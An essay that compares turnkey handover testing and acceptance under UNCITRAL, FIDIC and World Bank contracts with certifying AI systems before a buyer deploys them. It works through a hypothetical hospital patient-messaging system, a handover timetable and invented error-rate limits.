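# Turnkey handover tests as a model for certifying AI systems before a buyer takes them over

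## Turnkey contracts and the buyer who cannot inspect an AI system

In a turnkey contract, one contractor agrees to design, build and deliver a complete facility, ready to operate, usually for a fixed price. Buyers sign such contracts for power stations, factories and other industrial plants. The contract is called "turnkey" because the buyer need only turn a key to start the finished plant. Before handover, the plant has to pass tests that both sides agreed on in advance, and the results determine when the buyer must take it over.

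Companies, hospitals and public authorities now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they cannot examine from the inside. Like the buyer of a plant, they must decide whether the delivered system is fit to switch on. Turnkey handover is a worked-out procedure for deciding this by testing, which raises the question of whether an AI system that passed such tests could count as safe enough to deploy.

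### What the contractor and the buyer each take on

UNCITRAL's *Legal Guide on Drawing Up International Contracts* (1988), a handbook from the United Nations commission on trade law, describes a single contractor that agrees to transfer the technology, supply the design, equipment and materials, install the equipment, and do the building and civil engineering. The contractor also co-ordinates this work and is in principle liable for any delay or defect. It may hire subcontractors for what it cannot do itself, or several firms may take on the contract as a group. UNCITRAL suggests that a buyer dealing with a group may want joint and several liability, which lets it hold any one member to the whole contract without first showing whose work failed.

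The buyer (called the purchaser or the employer in construction documents) states what the plant must do and leaves the contractor to work out how. The World Bank's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a template the bank's borrowers use to invite bids for turnkey works, lets the buyer include an outline design but advises specifying performance rather than setting prescriptive requirements. The template takes its general conditions from the Silver Book, a standard turnkey contract from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. FIDIC also has a Red Book for works the buyer designs and a Yellow Book for works the contractor designs and builds. According to the law firm Aceris Law, the Silver Book places the most risk on the contractor of the three and gives the buyer the most certainty about price and completion date.

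Under an ordinary turnkey contract, the contractor promises a plant that works. UNCITRAL also describes a more demanding product-in-hand contract, in which the contractor promises that the buyer's own staff will be able to run the plant and reach agreed production targets. This distinction is relevant to any AI system that relies on the buyer's staff to catch its mistakes.

### Why buyers pay more for a single contractor

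A buyer may well pay less by hiring a designer, an equipment maker and a builder separately. UNCITRAL explains that a single contractor bears a high degree of risk, so it insures itself or sets money aside and includes the cost in its price. A buyer who splits the job avoids that extra charge but has to co-ordinate the firms, and may struggle to establish which of them is liable if the finished plant is defective. Some buyers cannot take on this work and risk. Trinity LLP's *The FIDIC Silver Book* gives the example of the project company, which investors create to own a single plant. It generally has no money beyond its committed finance to absorb cost increases, and it rarely has the experts to deal with technical problems on site.

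The World Bank lists four benefits of the turnkey approach. The buyer is more certain of the final cost and completion time. It supervises less and gains from the private sector's innovations. It also saves the time that a detailed engineering design would take, and it has a single point of responsibility.

The bank's list of limits is longer. The initial price is higher because it includes a risk premium, and later changes to the design or scope need a change order. Fewer firms bid, since a turnkey bid is expensive to prepare and not every firm can carry the risk. Contractors sometimes default, mainly because of thin margins and weak project controls. The buyer still needs enough expertise to evaluate the competing solutions "objectively and properly". The contractor also has an incentive to finish faster and more cheaply, which may reduce the quality of materials and workmanship.

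That incentive affects safety. UNCITRAL likewise warns that a turnkey contractor may care more about an attractive price than about durability, reliability and ease of maintenance. It adds, in the contractor's favour, that the contractor usually has no reason to include unnecessary features and technical safeguards, because the extra cost would make its offer uncompetitive. This may well be an advantage for a plant whose hazards engineers have known for decades. With an AI system, nobody can say as confidently which safeguards are unnecessary, and a supplier on a fixed price has little reason to add any that the contract does not name.

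A buyer who cannot inspect the work relies mainly on tests. The law firm CMS counts the testing regime among the buyer's key protections under the Silver Book because it makes the buyer's expectations measurable, for example as a level of output over a specified period. If the plant fails, the contractor may have to repeat the tests at its own cost while still bearing the risk for the works. But CMS also describes negotiations in which both sides concentrate on the commercial terms and leave the tests for one person to deal with in a hurry before the contract is signed.

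### How AI systems are sold

A model is the trained component at the centre of an AI product. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The whole system matters to a buyer, including the instructions, data, tools and safeguards with which the buyer will use the model. The model developer, which trained the model, may be a different company from the supplier, which sells the system.

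Many buyers pay for access to a model over the internet. The model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and the buyer's software sends it text and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Most customers cannot negotiate the terms. *Contracting around AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes off-the-shelf agreements for individuals and small businesses, enterprise options for larger ones, and negotiated deals for only the largest customers. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* reported in September 2026 that broad disclaimers of responsibility for outputs were still common for standardised AI products, although sophisticated customers increasingly ask for testing obligations and measurable accuracy standards.

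Buying from an integrator comes closer to a turnkey contract. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers firms that design, build and connect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) inside the customer's business. Some integrators charge for time and materials and promise no outcome. Others share savings and overruns with the customer, or deliver a defined result for a fixed or milestone-based price. An integrator working for a fixed price charges a risk premium, as a plant contractor does, especially if it must commit to performance before studying the customer's operations.

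The comparison with turnkey contracts is weaker when it comes to the model. A turnkey contractor who buys a turbine from another company is still responsible, in principle, for the whole plant. An AI integrator often builds on a model that another company trained, and it will resist guaranteeing what it does not control. Mayer Brown remarks that this reduces the value of a "turnkey" proposal. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* (2026) goes further, saying that customers are used to one vendor being accountable for the entire deliverable and that this arrangement breaks down in AI products with several vendors. The vendor may deal with errors from its own components but disclaim those from the model, and the customer's audit rights often do not extend to the model developer.

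Other buyers obtain the model itself. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The buyer, or a supplier working for it, can then run the model on its own machines and modify it. Customers also receive models as a physical copy or as a copy on their own infrastructure. The law firm Freshfields lists both among the European Commission's examples of market supply.

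### Why the buyer cannot look inside

If the model is available only through an API, the buyer cannot inspect its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs without seeing its weights or intermediate computations, and notes that most outside evaluators currently have only this level of access.

An organisation that runs a system built on someone else's model can inspect somewhat more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this grey-box access. The organisation can examine the logs, the prompts, the documents the system retrieves and the record of its actions, but not the weights or the training data. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and rerun the components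 it controls, but it depends on the model developer to find out whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The paper deals with investigations after an incident. A buyer deciding before the first day of use is worse off, because the system has not yet produced any logs from the buyer's own use.

Suppliers' own accounts of their products fill little of the gap. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed fact sheets in which AI vendors answered 23 open questions from a coalition of US state and local governments. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score there. Twenty-two disclosed little or nothing about training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number for it. One vendor offered "90% response accuracy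 based on internal testing" and did not describe the test data. The sheets are voluntary and often public, so a serious buyer may learn more in private talks, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors and agencies treated them as the start of a conversation. But not every purchase involves such a conversation. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how AI features enter public bodies through cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations that trigger no review.

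Suppliers may not know much more than buyers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators of openness, and the average score was 41. Training data was a weak area, as in earlier years, and six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic facts about the model such as its size and architecture. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations and of the type, provenance and curation of its training data, with an exemption for some open-source models. This helps the supplier, but a customer who buys the finished system does not deal directly with the developer, and even good documentation is still the developer's own account.

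Releasing a model's weights removes the secrecy but leaves most of the difficulty of inspecting it. An engineer can read a pressure vessel's wall thickness from a drawing and calculate whether the vessel will hold, but nobody can read weights this way. The European Commission's threshold for presuming that a model may be general-purpose corresponds to about a billion parameters, and no single parameter shows how the model will answer a question about chest pain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made some progress. It has trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text, and reports that its methods make unsafe behaviour easier to detect. This is specialist research, though, and a purchasing department cannot yet check a downloaded model the way an engineer checks a drawing. Weights also come without the training data. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release weights,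 but Stanford CRFM gave them 26 and 32 points.

### Testing the result instead

Buyers who cannot inspect an AI system could follow turnkey practice. Supplier and buyer would write readiness criteria into the contract, meaning measurable requirements that the system must meet. They would then test the complete system under the conditions in which the buyer will use it, with an independent tester if neither side trusts the other to do it. The buyer would take the system over only if it passed, and the results would support a safety sign-off, which is a decision, based on stated evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. None of this requires access to the weights or the training data. For example, a hospital manager with no knowledge of how the model works could have doctors count its wrong answers.

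Existing guidance on AI already includes parts of this procedure. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, written for financial firms, calls for retesting serious faults and documenting sign-off before deployment. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Handover with operational and management plan* treats the handover of an AI system in health care as a transfer of responsibility to the people who will operate and manage it. Both deal mainly with steps inside the organisation that will use the system. In a turnkey handover, by contrast, the buyer and the contractor have opposed interests, and payment can depend on the result.

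Plant buyers, however, can also check the work before the final tests. UNCITRAL devotes a chapter to inspections and tests during manufacture and construction, including the buyer's access to the places of manufacture, and a consulting engineer may check the contractor's work as it proceeds. By the time of the final tests, the buyer's engineers may have spent years watching the plant being made. The buyer of an AI system has usually seen none of its development, so it would have to rely far more on the same tests.

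The supplier still has obligations after passing the handover tests. Handover runs from the first completion tests to acceptance, which is the buyer's formal statement that the works are free of serious defects, or that it will not use the remedies reserved for such defects. Acceptance ends only some of the contractor's duties, though people often assume it ends them all. According to UNCITRAL, the relationship essentially closes with completion, acceptance and payment, and the buyer then bears the commercial risk of running the plant, but the contractor remains bound by its quality guarantee and by any promise of spare parts or later services.

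In a hypothetical case, a hospital group buys an AI system to answer about 50,000 written messages from patients a month. Patients ask about appointments, repeat prescriptions, side effects and new symptoms, and the system is supposed to pass urgent cases to a nurse. The supplier, a software firm, works for a fixed price and builds on another company's model, which it accesses over the internet. The hospital group can read the supplier's instructions to the model and every message and reply, but it cannot see the model's weights or training data and has no contract with the model's developer. If one reply in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, the system would send about five such replies a month.

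## The order of tests and certificates at handover

At handover, a finished plant goes through a series of tests, and the two sides sign a document after most of them. A signature can transfer a risk, trigger a payment or end a legal right, so the contract has to fix the order of the steps as well as their content. UNCITRAL describes the general procedure in chapter XIII of its guide, as advice to people drafting a contract. Most of its rules are options, and the parties can agree on different ones.

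### Completion tests and trial operation

Handover begins when the contractor notifies the buyer that it has finished building. The contractor then has to prove this with completion tests, which check that it has supplied everything and that the plant runs safely. UNCITRAL lists visual inspection, calibration of instruments, safety tests, dry runs and mechanical operation of the plant. The testers also check the documents the buyer's staff will need, such as instruction manuals, and may count the spare parts. The country's law may require further tests before anyone can operate the plant.

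The contractor normally pays for these tests, although the buyer may have to supply things such as electric power. Both sides attend. A buyer who unavoidably can't attend can ask for a later date. If the buyer simply stays away, the contractor can run the tests and sign the report alone.

Both sides normally sign the test report, which gives the dates of the tests and the result. If the plant fails, the report lists what is still missing. If it passes, the report lists any defects found and sets a deadline for repairing them. The contract may allow the plant to pass without minor items whose absence does not prevent the performance tests. Legally, completion matters mainly for timing. Until the plant passes, the contractor has not finished and may be liable for delay if it misses the contract date.

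The parties may then agree on a period of trial operation, so that the plant can run in and reach normal operating conditions before anyone measures its performance. During this period the contractor trains the buyer's staff, supervises the plant's operation and repairs defects as fast as it can. UNCITRAL advises the parties to settle in advance how long the period lasts and who provides and pays for staff, energy and raw materials. Its guide mentions no certificate for this stage.

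### Take-over, performance tests and acceptance

At take-over the buyer takes physical possession of the plant. Both sides sign a statement describing the plant's condition on that date. Take-over may also start the defects period, pass the risk of loss or damage to the buyer, and require the buyer to pay a further part of the price.

"Risk" here covers only accidents and the acts of outsiders for whom neither side is responsible. If a storm damages the plant while the contractor bears the risk, the contractor must repair it at its own expense. Once the risk has passed to the buyer, the buyer still owes the full price despite such damage.

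Performance tests measure whether the plant reaches the levels promised in the contract. They may cover the quantity and quality of its output, the energy and raw materials it consumes, and its behaviour under different operating conditions. The contractor conducts the tests with both sides present, and both sign a report containing the procedures, the readings and a verdict. If the parties disagree about a reading, the report can record both views, and the contract may also require an independent expert's signature. UNCITRAL suggests counting the tests as successful if they reveal no serious defects, so a plant can pass with smaller ones.

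Once the plant passes its tests, the buyer has a fixed time to accept it. Both sides sign an acceptance statement that gives the date, lists the remaining defects and sets a timetable for repairing them. The buyer cannot delay acceptance by refusing to sign, because the contract can then date acceptance from the end of the successful tests.

A buyer that accepts the plant may lose its right to terminate the contract over defects and hand the plant back, though it can still ask for repairs or a lower price. The buyer should therefore raise any doubts about safety before it accepts.

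### Why take-over can come before or after acceptance

The order depends mainly on who runs the plant during trial operation. If the buyer's staff run it under the contractor's supervision, they need possession first, so the buyer takes the plant over after the completion tests and accepts it once it has passed its performance tests. Under a product-in-hand contract, the contractor runs the plant and keeps possession during the trial, so the buyer accepts the plant after the performance tests and takes it over at the same time or later.

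If there is no trial period, performance tests can come directly after completion, followed by acceptance and then take-over. There is no take-over if the buyer has held the site throughout, which may happen when several contractors build on it at the same time.

A buyer who takes over a plant before the acceptance tests may bear the risk of accidents to it before it has been shown to perform as required. In return, the buyer's staff learn to run the plant before the tests, and the buyer can still reject the plant if it fails them.

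A hospital buying an AI system would probably have to take it over before a realistic trial, because the trial needs the hospital's own staff and its patients' messages. Physical possession means little when the model runs on another company's computers. The nearest equivalent is being able to choose which patients the system reaches and to switch it off.

### Taking over under the Silver Book

FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for EPC/Turnkey Projects* (2017) is the second edition of the Silver Book, which was first published in 1999. White & Case's *Introduction to the FIDIC suite of contracts* (2020) reported that the 1999 forms were still the ones in widespread use more than two years after the 2017 forms appeared.

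The Silver Book divides the tests before take-over into three stages, which Uno, Murata and Murabayashi (2025) set out in the default order. Pre-commissioning tests check that each item of plant can safely go on to the next stage. Commissioning tests check that the plant operates safely and as specified. The plant must then run reliably during trial operation. The employer (the buyer) takes over only after all three stages, whereas under UNCITRAL's scheme a buyer may take over before the trial.

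If the plant passes these tests, the employer issues a Taking-Over Certificate. The contractor must show that the works comply with the contract, apart from relatively minor defects and unfinished items (Godwin, 2020, *Testing on and After Completion and Employer's Taking Over*).

The employer becomes responsible for looking after the plant when this certificate is issued. FIDIC's 2017 wording tied this change to the date of completion, which can fall before the certificate is issued. FIDIC (2022) reprints a 2018 correction that ties it to the issue of the certificate instead, and adds a further correction to include cases in which the contract only treats the certificate as issued. The certificate also has financial effects, such as making any part of the employer's advance payment that the contractor has not yet paid back due immediately.

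Some testing may follow take-over. Training slides from FIDIC (2023) list Tests after Completion among the contractor's duties under the Yellow and Silver Books. According to CMS, these tests can show whether the plant performs acceptably under normal operating conditions, and a failure may lead to a deduction as damages. The employer is already running the plant by then, so passing these tests can't be a condition for starting it up, but they can still reveal problems that appear only in ordinary use.

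The Silver Book also differs from its sister contracts in who makes the decisions. Under the Yellow Book, FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Plant and Design-Build* (2017), an Engineer certifies payments and rules on claims. The Silver Book has no Engineer, so the employer issues the Taking-Over Certificate, and the Employer's Representative decides matters such as extra time and changes to the price. A contractor who disagrees can go to a dispute board and then to arbitration.

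This gives the buyer considerable power, but the certificate is only as reliable as the buyer's judgement. An industrial company can hire engineers who understand boilers, but the buyer of an AI system may have nobody who can tell whether the supplier's test results mean what they appear to mean. A buyer in a hurry to start also has an incentive to sign.

### What happens when the plant fails

A contractor whose plant fails its performance tests has to repeat them. Under UNCITRAL's model clause, the contractor also pays the buyer's reasonable costs of the repetition. The clause limits the number of repeats and the time for them, with figures the parties fill in. The limit binds only the contractor, so the buyer may demand further attempts once it is reached. A limit is even more useful with an AI system, because every extra attempt gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

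A contractor gains nothing by delaying the tests. If it misses the deadline without an excuse, the plant can be treated under the contract as having failed them and having serious defects.

After the last permitted failure, the buyer's position depends on how bad the defects are. UNCITRAL distinguishes these cases:

- If a serious defect is known to be incurable, the buyer may terminate the contract.
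- If a serious defect seemed curable but the plant still fails its last tests, the buyer may terminate or bring in another contractor at the first contractor's expense.
- If the defects are not serious, the buyer has to accept the plant. It can require repairs, and if these fail it may reduce the price or have someone else do the work. For some small shortfalls, the contract may allow only a price reduction.

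A buyer may also choose to accept a plant with serious defects, for instance because it would rather have a cheaper plant than none.

The Silver Book works in a similar way. According to CMS, the 1999 edition allows damages for delay to build up while the employer withholds the certificate. If the failures continue, the employer may do the necessary work itself at the contractor's cost or reduce the price by a reasonable sum. The employer may terminate only if the defect deprives it of "substantially the whole benefit" of the works or of a major part of them. It can then recover everything it has paid, plus its financing costs and the cost of dismantling the plant and clearing the site. The contents of the *FIDIC Silver Book Companion* show that the 2017 edition still has separate clauses on delayed tests, retesting and failure to pass.

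These remedies suit a plant that produces less than it should. If a factory reaches 95% of its promised output, its owner gets most of what they paid for, and a discount can make up the rest. The remedies work much less well for dangerous errors. If the hospital group's system sent five dangerous replies a month, its supplier could plausibly argue that the group was getting nearly the whole benefit of the contract and was entitled only to a discount, which would not protect the patients.

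The parties can avoid this result by defining in the contract which defects count as serious, as UNCITRAL advises. An AI contract could count every breach of a safety criterion as serious, however well the system performs otherwise. The buyer could then refuse acceptance without having to show that the system was nearly worthless.

### Acceptance without a passed test

A contract may treat the buyer as having accepted a plant that never passed its performance tests, which lawyers call deemed acceptance. Under UNCITRAL's model clause, this can happen when the buyer prevents the tests, for example by failing to provide help the contractor needs. The contractor may then deliver a notice, and acceptance occurs on the day the notice arrives. Without such a rule, a buyer could postpone acceptance indefinitely by obstructing the tests.

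The model clause also covers delays that neither side is responsible for, such as an inspecting organisation failing to attend. In that case, the parties operate the plant for an agreed period, roughly as long as the tests would have taken. If no serious defects appear, acceptance occurs at the end of the period.

Both rules are fair ways to settle a commercial dispute, but they provide little evidence of safety. A notice from the contractor adds no evidence that the plant works. A period of operation adds some, but it may not have included the difficult conditions that a proper test would. An organisation that deploys an AI system should therefore keep its safety sign-off separate from legal acceptance, because it may have accepted a system that nobody has tested.

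Under provisional acceptance, the buyer takes possession of the plant but makes its acceptance conditional, for instance on the repair of defects that the performance tests revealed, and keeps remedies that it would otherwise lose. UNCITRAL finds this arrangement mainly in contracts that do not distinguish take-over from acceptance. It points out that the parties can get much the same result by letting the buyer take over the plant even if the tests fail, but requiring it to accept the plant only after they succeed. Parties that use provisional acceptance should state whether its legal effects begin at once or only when the contractor has met the conditions.

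### The World Bank's version for computer systems

Buyers of computer systems already use a procedure of this kind. The World Bank's *General Conditions of Contract* for information systems cover hardware, software and the work of making them operate together. Some health authorities use the bank's information-systems documents, as in *Supply, delivery, installation & commissioning of NQCL's 40-User Laboratory Information Management System* (2026), from Kenya's State Department for Medical Services.

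The supplier delivers the system, checks it and reports that it is ready. The buyer's project manager then has 14 days to issue an Installation Certificate or list defects. The supplier next commissions the system, operating it so that the operational acceptance tests can take place. These tests check the system against the technical requirements and against the standard of performance quoted in the supplier's proposal. The buyer is mainly responsible for them and the supplier must co-operate fully, whereas UNCITRAL has the contractor conduct performance tests.

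If the system passes, the supplier asks for an Operational Acceptance Certificate and the project manager again has 14 days to respond. If it fails, the supplier corrects the faults and the buyer tests it again, as often as necessary. The conditions set no maximum number of repeats. To end this cycle, the buyer can consider terminating the contract and keeping the performance security, money the supplier guarantees in case it fails to perform.

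The parties can also divide a system into parts and test each one separately, though the supplier may still have to obtain a certificate for the whole system at the end. Testing in parts would suit the hospital group, which might accept the system's answers about appointments before its answers about symptoms. The group would still need to test the combined system, because a patient may ask about both in one message.

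The buyer can accept the whole system without a successful test in several ways:

- It uses the system for 60 consecutive days.
- For reasons attributable to the buyer, the tests do not succeed within 90 days of installation or another agreed period.
- The project manager does not answer the supplier's request for a certificate within 14 days.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government agency that funds development projects, has softened the rule on silence. Its *Standard Bidding Document for Procurement of Information Systems* (2025) requires the supplier to send a reminder and wait three more days, but keeps the rule on 60 days' use.

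For payroll software, 60 days of use is reasonable evidence because employees notice when their pay is wrong, but a patient may not notice that a fluent answer about side effects is wrong. The hospital group's system would answer about 100,000 messages in 60 days. If one reply in 10,000 were dangerous, it would send about ten dangerous replies, and the group might not hear about any of them before the system counted as accepted.

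The buyer also becomes responsible for loss or damage earlier with an information system than it usually does with a plant. UNCITRAL advises that a single contractor should bear the risk of loss or damage until take-over or acceptance, and under the Silver Book the contractor looks after the works until the Taking-Over Certificate. Under the *General Conditions of Contract*, the buyer becomes responsible for an information system on delivery and pays for any loss or damage from then until acceptance, unless the supplier, its employees or its subcontractors caused it. The buyer may therefore have to pay for repairs to a system it has not yet tested.

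The rule makes some sense for equipment. UNCITRAL recommends giving weight to physical possession when allocating risk, because the party who holds the property can usually protect it best. Delivered servers will often be in the buyer's building. But when a model runs on its developer's computers, neither the hospital group nor its supplier possesses it.

Damage to the system would worry the group far less than harm to a patient who follows a bad answer. Under a separate clause in the bank's conditions, the supplier must compensate the buyer for losses from injuries during installation, testing and commissioning if the supplier or a subcontractor was negligent. Negligence could be hard to show when nobody can explain why the model wrote a particular reply, so the parties to an AI contract would do better to state who pays for harm during the trial.

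### A timeline for the hospital group

In the hypothetical hospital case, the two sides could adapt these steps as follows. All the dates are in 2027.

| Date | Handover step | What happens with the AI system | Document and legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Notice of completion | The supplier reports that the system is ready and identifies the versions of the model and instructions. | A written notice starts the time limit for completion tests. |
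| 8–12 March | Completion tests | Both sides send invented messages through the system. They check that urgent cases reach a nurse, that the logs are complete and that staff can switch the system off. | Both sides sign a report listing minor defects and repair dates. |
| 15 March | Take-over | The group takes control of the connection to patients' messages. | Both sides sign a take-over statement, and part of the price falls due. |
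| 15 March–9 April | Trial operation | The system drafts answers to live messages. Staff approve or correct every answer before it goes out, while the supplier trains them and repairs faults. | There is no certificate. The group keeps its right to reject the system. |
| 12–23 April | Performance tests | The supplier stops changing the system. Doctors mark its drafts against the readiness criteria, and staff still approve every answer. | Both sides sign a report of the results by 30 April. |
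| 7 May | Acceptance, if the system has passed | The group makes its safety sign-off, and the system begins to answer routine messages without prior approval. | Both sides sign an acceptance statement. The defects period begins, and the group may lose its right to terminate over defects. |
| 17–28 May and 14–25 June | Repeat tests, if the system has failed | The supplier corrects the faults before each attempt. Staff go on approving every answer. | After a second failed repeat, the group may terminate the contract. |
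| 6–17 September | Test after completion | Doctors mark a sample of answers that went out without approval. | A failure leads to damages, and staff start approving answers again. |

The doctors should mark each draft before anyone corrects it. Otherwise the results would reflect the human checkers' corrections as well as the system's work, and the checkers will no longer see routine answers after acceptance.

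Approving all 50,000 answers a month, at one minute each, would also take more than 800 hours, which is full-time work for five or six people. The group could limit the trial to a few clinics, but it would then see fewer messages and fewer unusual ones. Tired staff may also start approving drafts without reading them properly.

The group would have to adapt the World Bank's conditions to this timetable. They forbid production use before formal acceptance testing begins, and a trial on live messages may well count as production use. They also provide for acceptance after 60 consecutive days of use. Counting from 15 March, the sixtieth day is 13 May, four days before the first repeat test. If the system failed in April, the group could therefore accept it in May without signing anything, while staff were still correcting its answers. To prevent this, the contract should say that use under staff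 approval never counts towards acceptance.

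## Writing the readiness criteria

The hospital group's timetable works only if doctors can compare the system's drafts with agreed readiness criteria. The two sides have to write these criteria before they sign the contract, because a supplier working for a fixed price will resist any requirement the buyer adds later.

### What a plant contract specifies

If a contractor promises only that a gas-fired power station will produce 400 megawatts (MW), the plant could meet that promise by reaching that output once, for ten minutes on a cold morning. UNCITRAL advises the parties to describe the performance tests in the contract, including their duration, the criteria the plant must meet, the methods of measurement and analysis, and the tolerances.

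The parties might agree on a run of 72 hours. They would probably measure the electricity that leaves the site, because the plant uses some of its output to drive its own pumps and fans. They would choose the meter and a formula for converting its reading to a standard air temperature, since gas turbines produce less power in hot weather. They would also set a tolerance for measurement error. If the meter is accurate to within 1%, a plant producing 400 MW could give a reading of 398, and the parties have to specify in the contract whether this counts as a pass.

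The result also depends on what the buyer supplies, so the contract should cover the buyer's part in both trial operation and the performance tests. If the buyer supplies poorer gas than the contract assumes, a low reading may not be the contractor's fault.

Some parts of a plant do not suit this kind of measurement. For buildings and civil engineering, UNCITRAL suggests that the contract may require only completion tests.

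### Guaranteed and minimum levels

A contract can set a guaranteed level and a lower minimum level for the same quantity. If the plant misses the guaranteed level, the contractor pays liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in the contract for a stated shortfall. The buyer must still accept the plant unless it also misses the minimum level, in which case the buyer may reject it.

In an invented example, the contractor guarantees 400 MW, the minimum is 380 MW, and each missing kilowatt costs the contractor $1,500. The plant produces 392 MW in its test. It is 8,000 kilowatts short, so the contractor pays 8,000 × $1,500 = $12 million and the buyer accepts the plant. At 380 MW the contractor would pay $30 million. At 379 MW the buyer could reject the plant, so the tolerance matters most close to the minimum.

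According to Trinity LLP, the 2017 Silver Book was among the first FIDIC contracts to include liquidated damages for performance. Parties to power projects and some process plant projects were already adding such terms, often more complex ones, because their plants had to reach specific measured levels before take-over.

The arrangement works because both sides can estimate in advance what a missing kilowatt is worth. The buyer's lost electricity sales grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall. The buyer does not have to prove its loss afterwards, and the contractor knows how much money it is risking.

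### Pricing a safety failure

Dangerous answers to patients are much harder to price, because the patient suffers the harm but the hospital group would receive the payment. A price also lets the supplier pay damages instead of fixing a fault. If a fault costs $2 million to remove and the damages for leaving it in are $500,000, a supplier that cares only about money will leave it in, and the hospital group would then be taking money to expose its patients to a known danger.

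One reply is that industrial plants can kill people too, and that turnkey contracts therefore include pass-or-fail tests, such as the safety tests at completion. A contractor whose boiler leaks under pressure has to repair it, not just offer a discount. An AI contract could likewise let the supplier pay damages for slow answers but require the system to meet a pass mark on tests for dangerous ones.

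This is a good reply about the form of the contract, but the pass mark is harder to choose. Engineers can test a boiler at more than its working pressure, which leaves a margin of safety. No comparable test shows that a language model will never give a dangerous answer, and an honest supplier could not promise it. The criterion therefore has to be a rate of dangerous answers, and somebody has to decide what rate is tolerable.

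Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that this decision is a value judgement, as are the choices of what to measure and on which data. They find that neither legal guidelines nor technical practice clearly settles what counts as the "appropriate level of accuracy" that the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems, so a buyer cannot simply look the number up.

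### What the model clauses leave blank

Several organisations publish standard clauses for AI contracts. The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), which assume English law, come in a version that favours the supplier and another that favours the customer.

The supplier version covers an off-the-shelf product and assumes that the model is ready to use, so it has only "n/a" where the customer version deals with training, acceptance testing and test records. The supplier promises that the system will operate "materially in accordance with the Specification", but the customer acknowledges that the supplier has not trained or tested it for any specific use by the customer. A hospital that signed this version might be buying a system that its supplier had never tried on patients' messages.

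Under the customer version, both sides carry out acceptance tests according to a schedule that is left blank. The supplier also warrants that it has tested the system in real-life conditions that reflect the customer's intended use. The supplier must keep the test records. If any are missing, an optional clause presumes against the supplier on any point those records would have helped to prove.

In its drafting notes, the Society for Computers & Law advises parties to agree on measurable benchmarks, because general promises such as fitness for purpose are too vague to settle disputes efficiently. It also doubts that ordinary software acceptance suits AI, which needs testing and monitoring throughout its use. One clause requires the supplier to test for discrimination before installation but does not specify what happens if the system fails. The Society suggests either treating failure as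 a material breach or allowing repairs and a repeat test.

Public bodies in the European Union can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to their contracts. The Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. The clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, so the clauses require numbers. However, the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. The annex on robustness and security lists several kinds of attack, such as inputs designed to make the model err, but gives no figure for how often the system must withstand them.

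The supplier runs these tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Delivery occurs when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. In a plant contract, a similar notice would only start the completion tests. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, if necessary through an independent auditor, but the clauses contain no acceptance procedure. When the Commission published an earlier version in 2023, it said buyers should attach the clauses to an agreement that already covers acceptance, payment and liability.

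There is also a light version for AI that is not high-risk, available in Dutch as the European Commission's *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025). It includes the same duty to test against thresholds and the same empty annex, but no right to audit.

| Clauses | Tests before use | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Society for Computers & Law, supplier version | No acceptance tests | None |
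| Society for Computers & Law, customer version | Acceptance tests by both sides | Blank schedule, with advice to use measurable benchmarks |
| European Commission, high-risk version | Tests by the supplier before delivery | Thresholds compulsory, values blank |
| European Commission, light version | Tests by the supplier before delivery | Thresholds compulsory, values blank |

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the Commission's article on accuracy "an empty shell". He expects that only a few very skilled public buyers could fill in the annexes properly. The rest would refer to technical standards, negotiate the content with suppliers or ask bidders to propose it, which would leave the supplier with much of the control over the criteria its own system must meet.

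Some blanks are almost unavoidable in a general template, though. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work because high-risk AI has so many uses. Sanchez-Graells' remedy, a library of developed options for each annex, is compatible with their argument. A hospital would find a worked example for patient messages more useful than an empty page.

### Draft criteria for the hospital system

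The hospital group would have to fill in the blanks itself, and could begin with the permitted uses. The system may answer questions about appointments, about repeat prescriptions that a doctor has already approved, and about side effects described in the hospital's own leaflets. It may ask about new symptoms only to decide how urgently staff should read the message. It must pass excluded requests to staff, including requests for a diagnosis, a change of dose or an interpretation of test results, and questions about other patients.

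The limits below are invented. They assume that 200 of the 50,000 monthly messages are urgent and that 2,000 contain excluded requests.

| What the testers count | Highest acceptable rate | Number per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors: answers that could lead to death or lasting injury | 1 in 10,000 answers | 5 |
| Moderate errors: answers that could cause pain or delay treatment, without lasting injury | 1 in 1,000 answers | 50 |
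| Minor errors, such as a wrong opening time | 1 in 100 answers | 500 |
| Urgent messages that do not reach a nurse within five minutes | 1 in 100 urgent messages | 2 |
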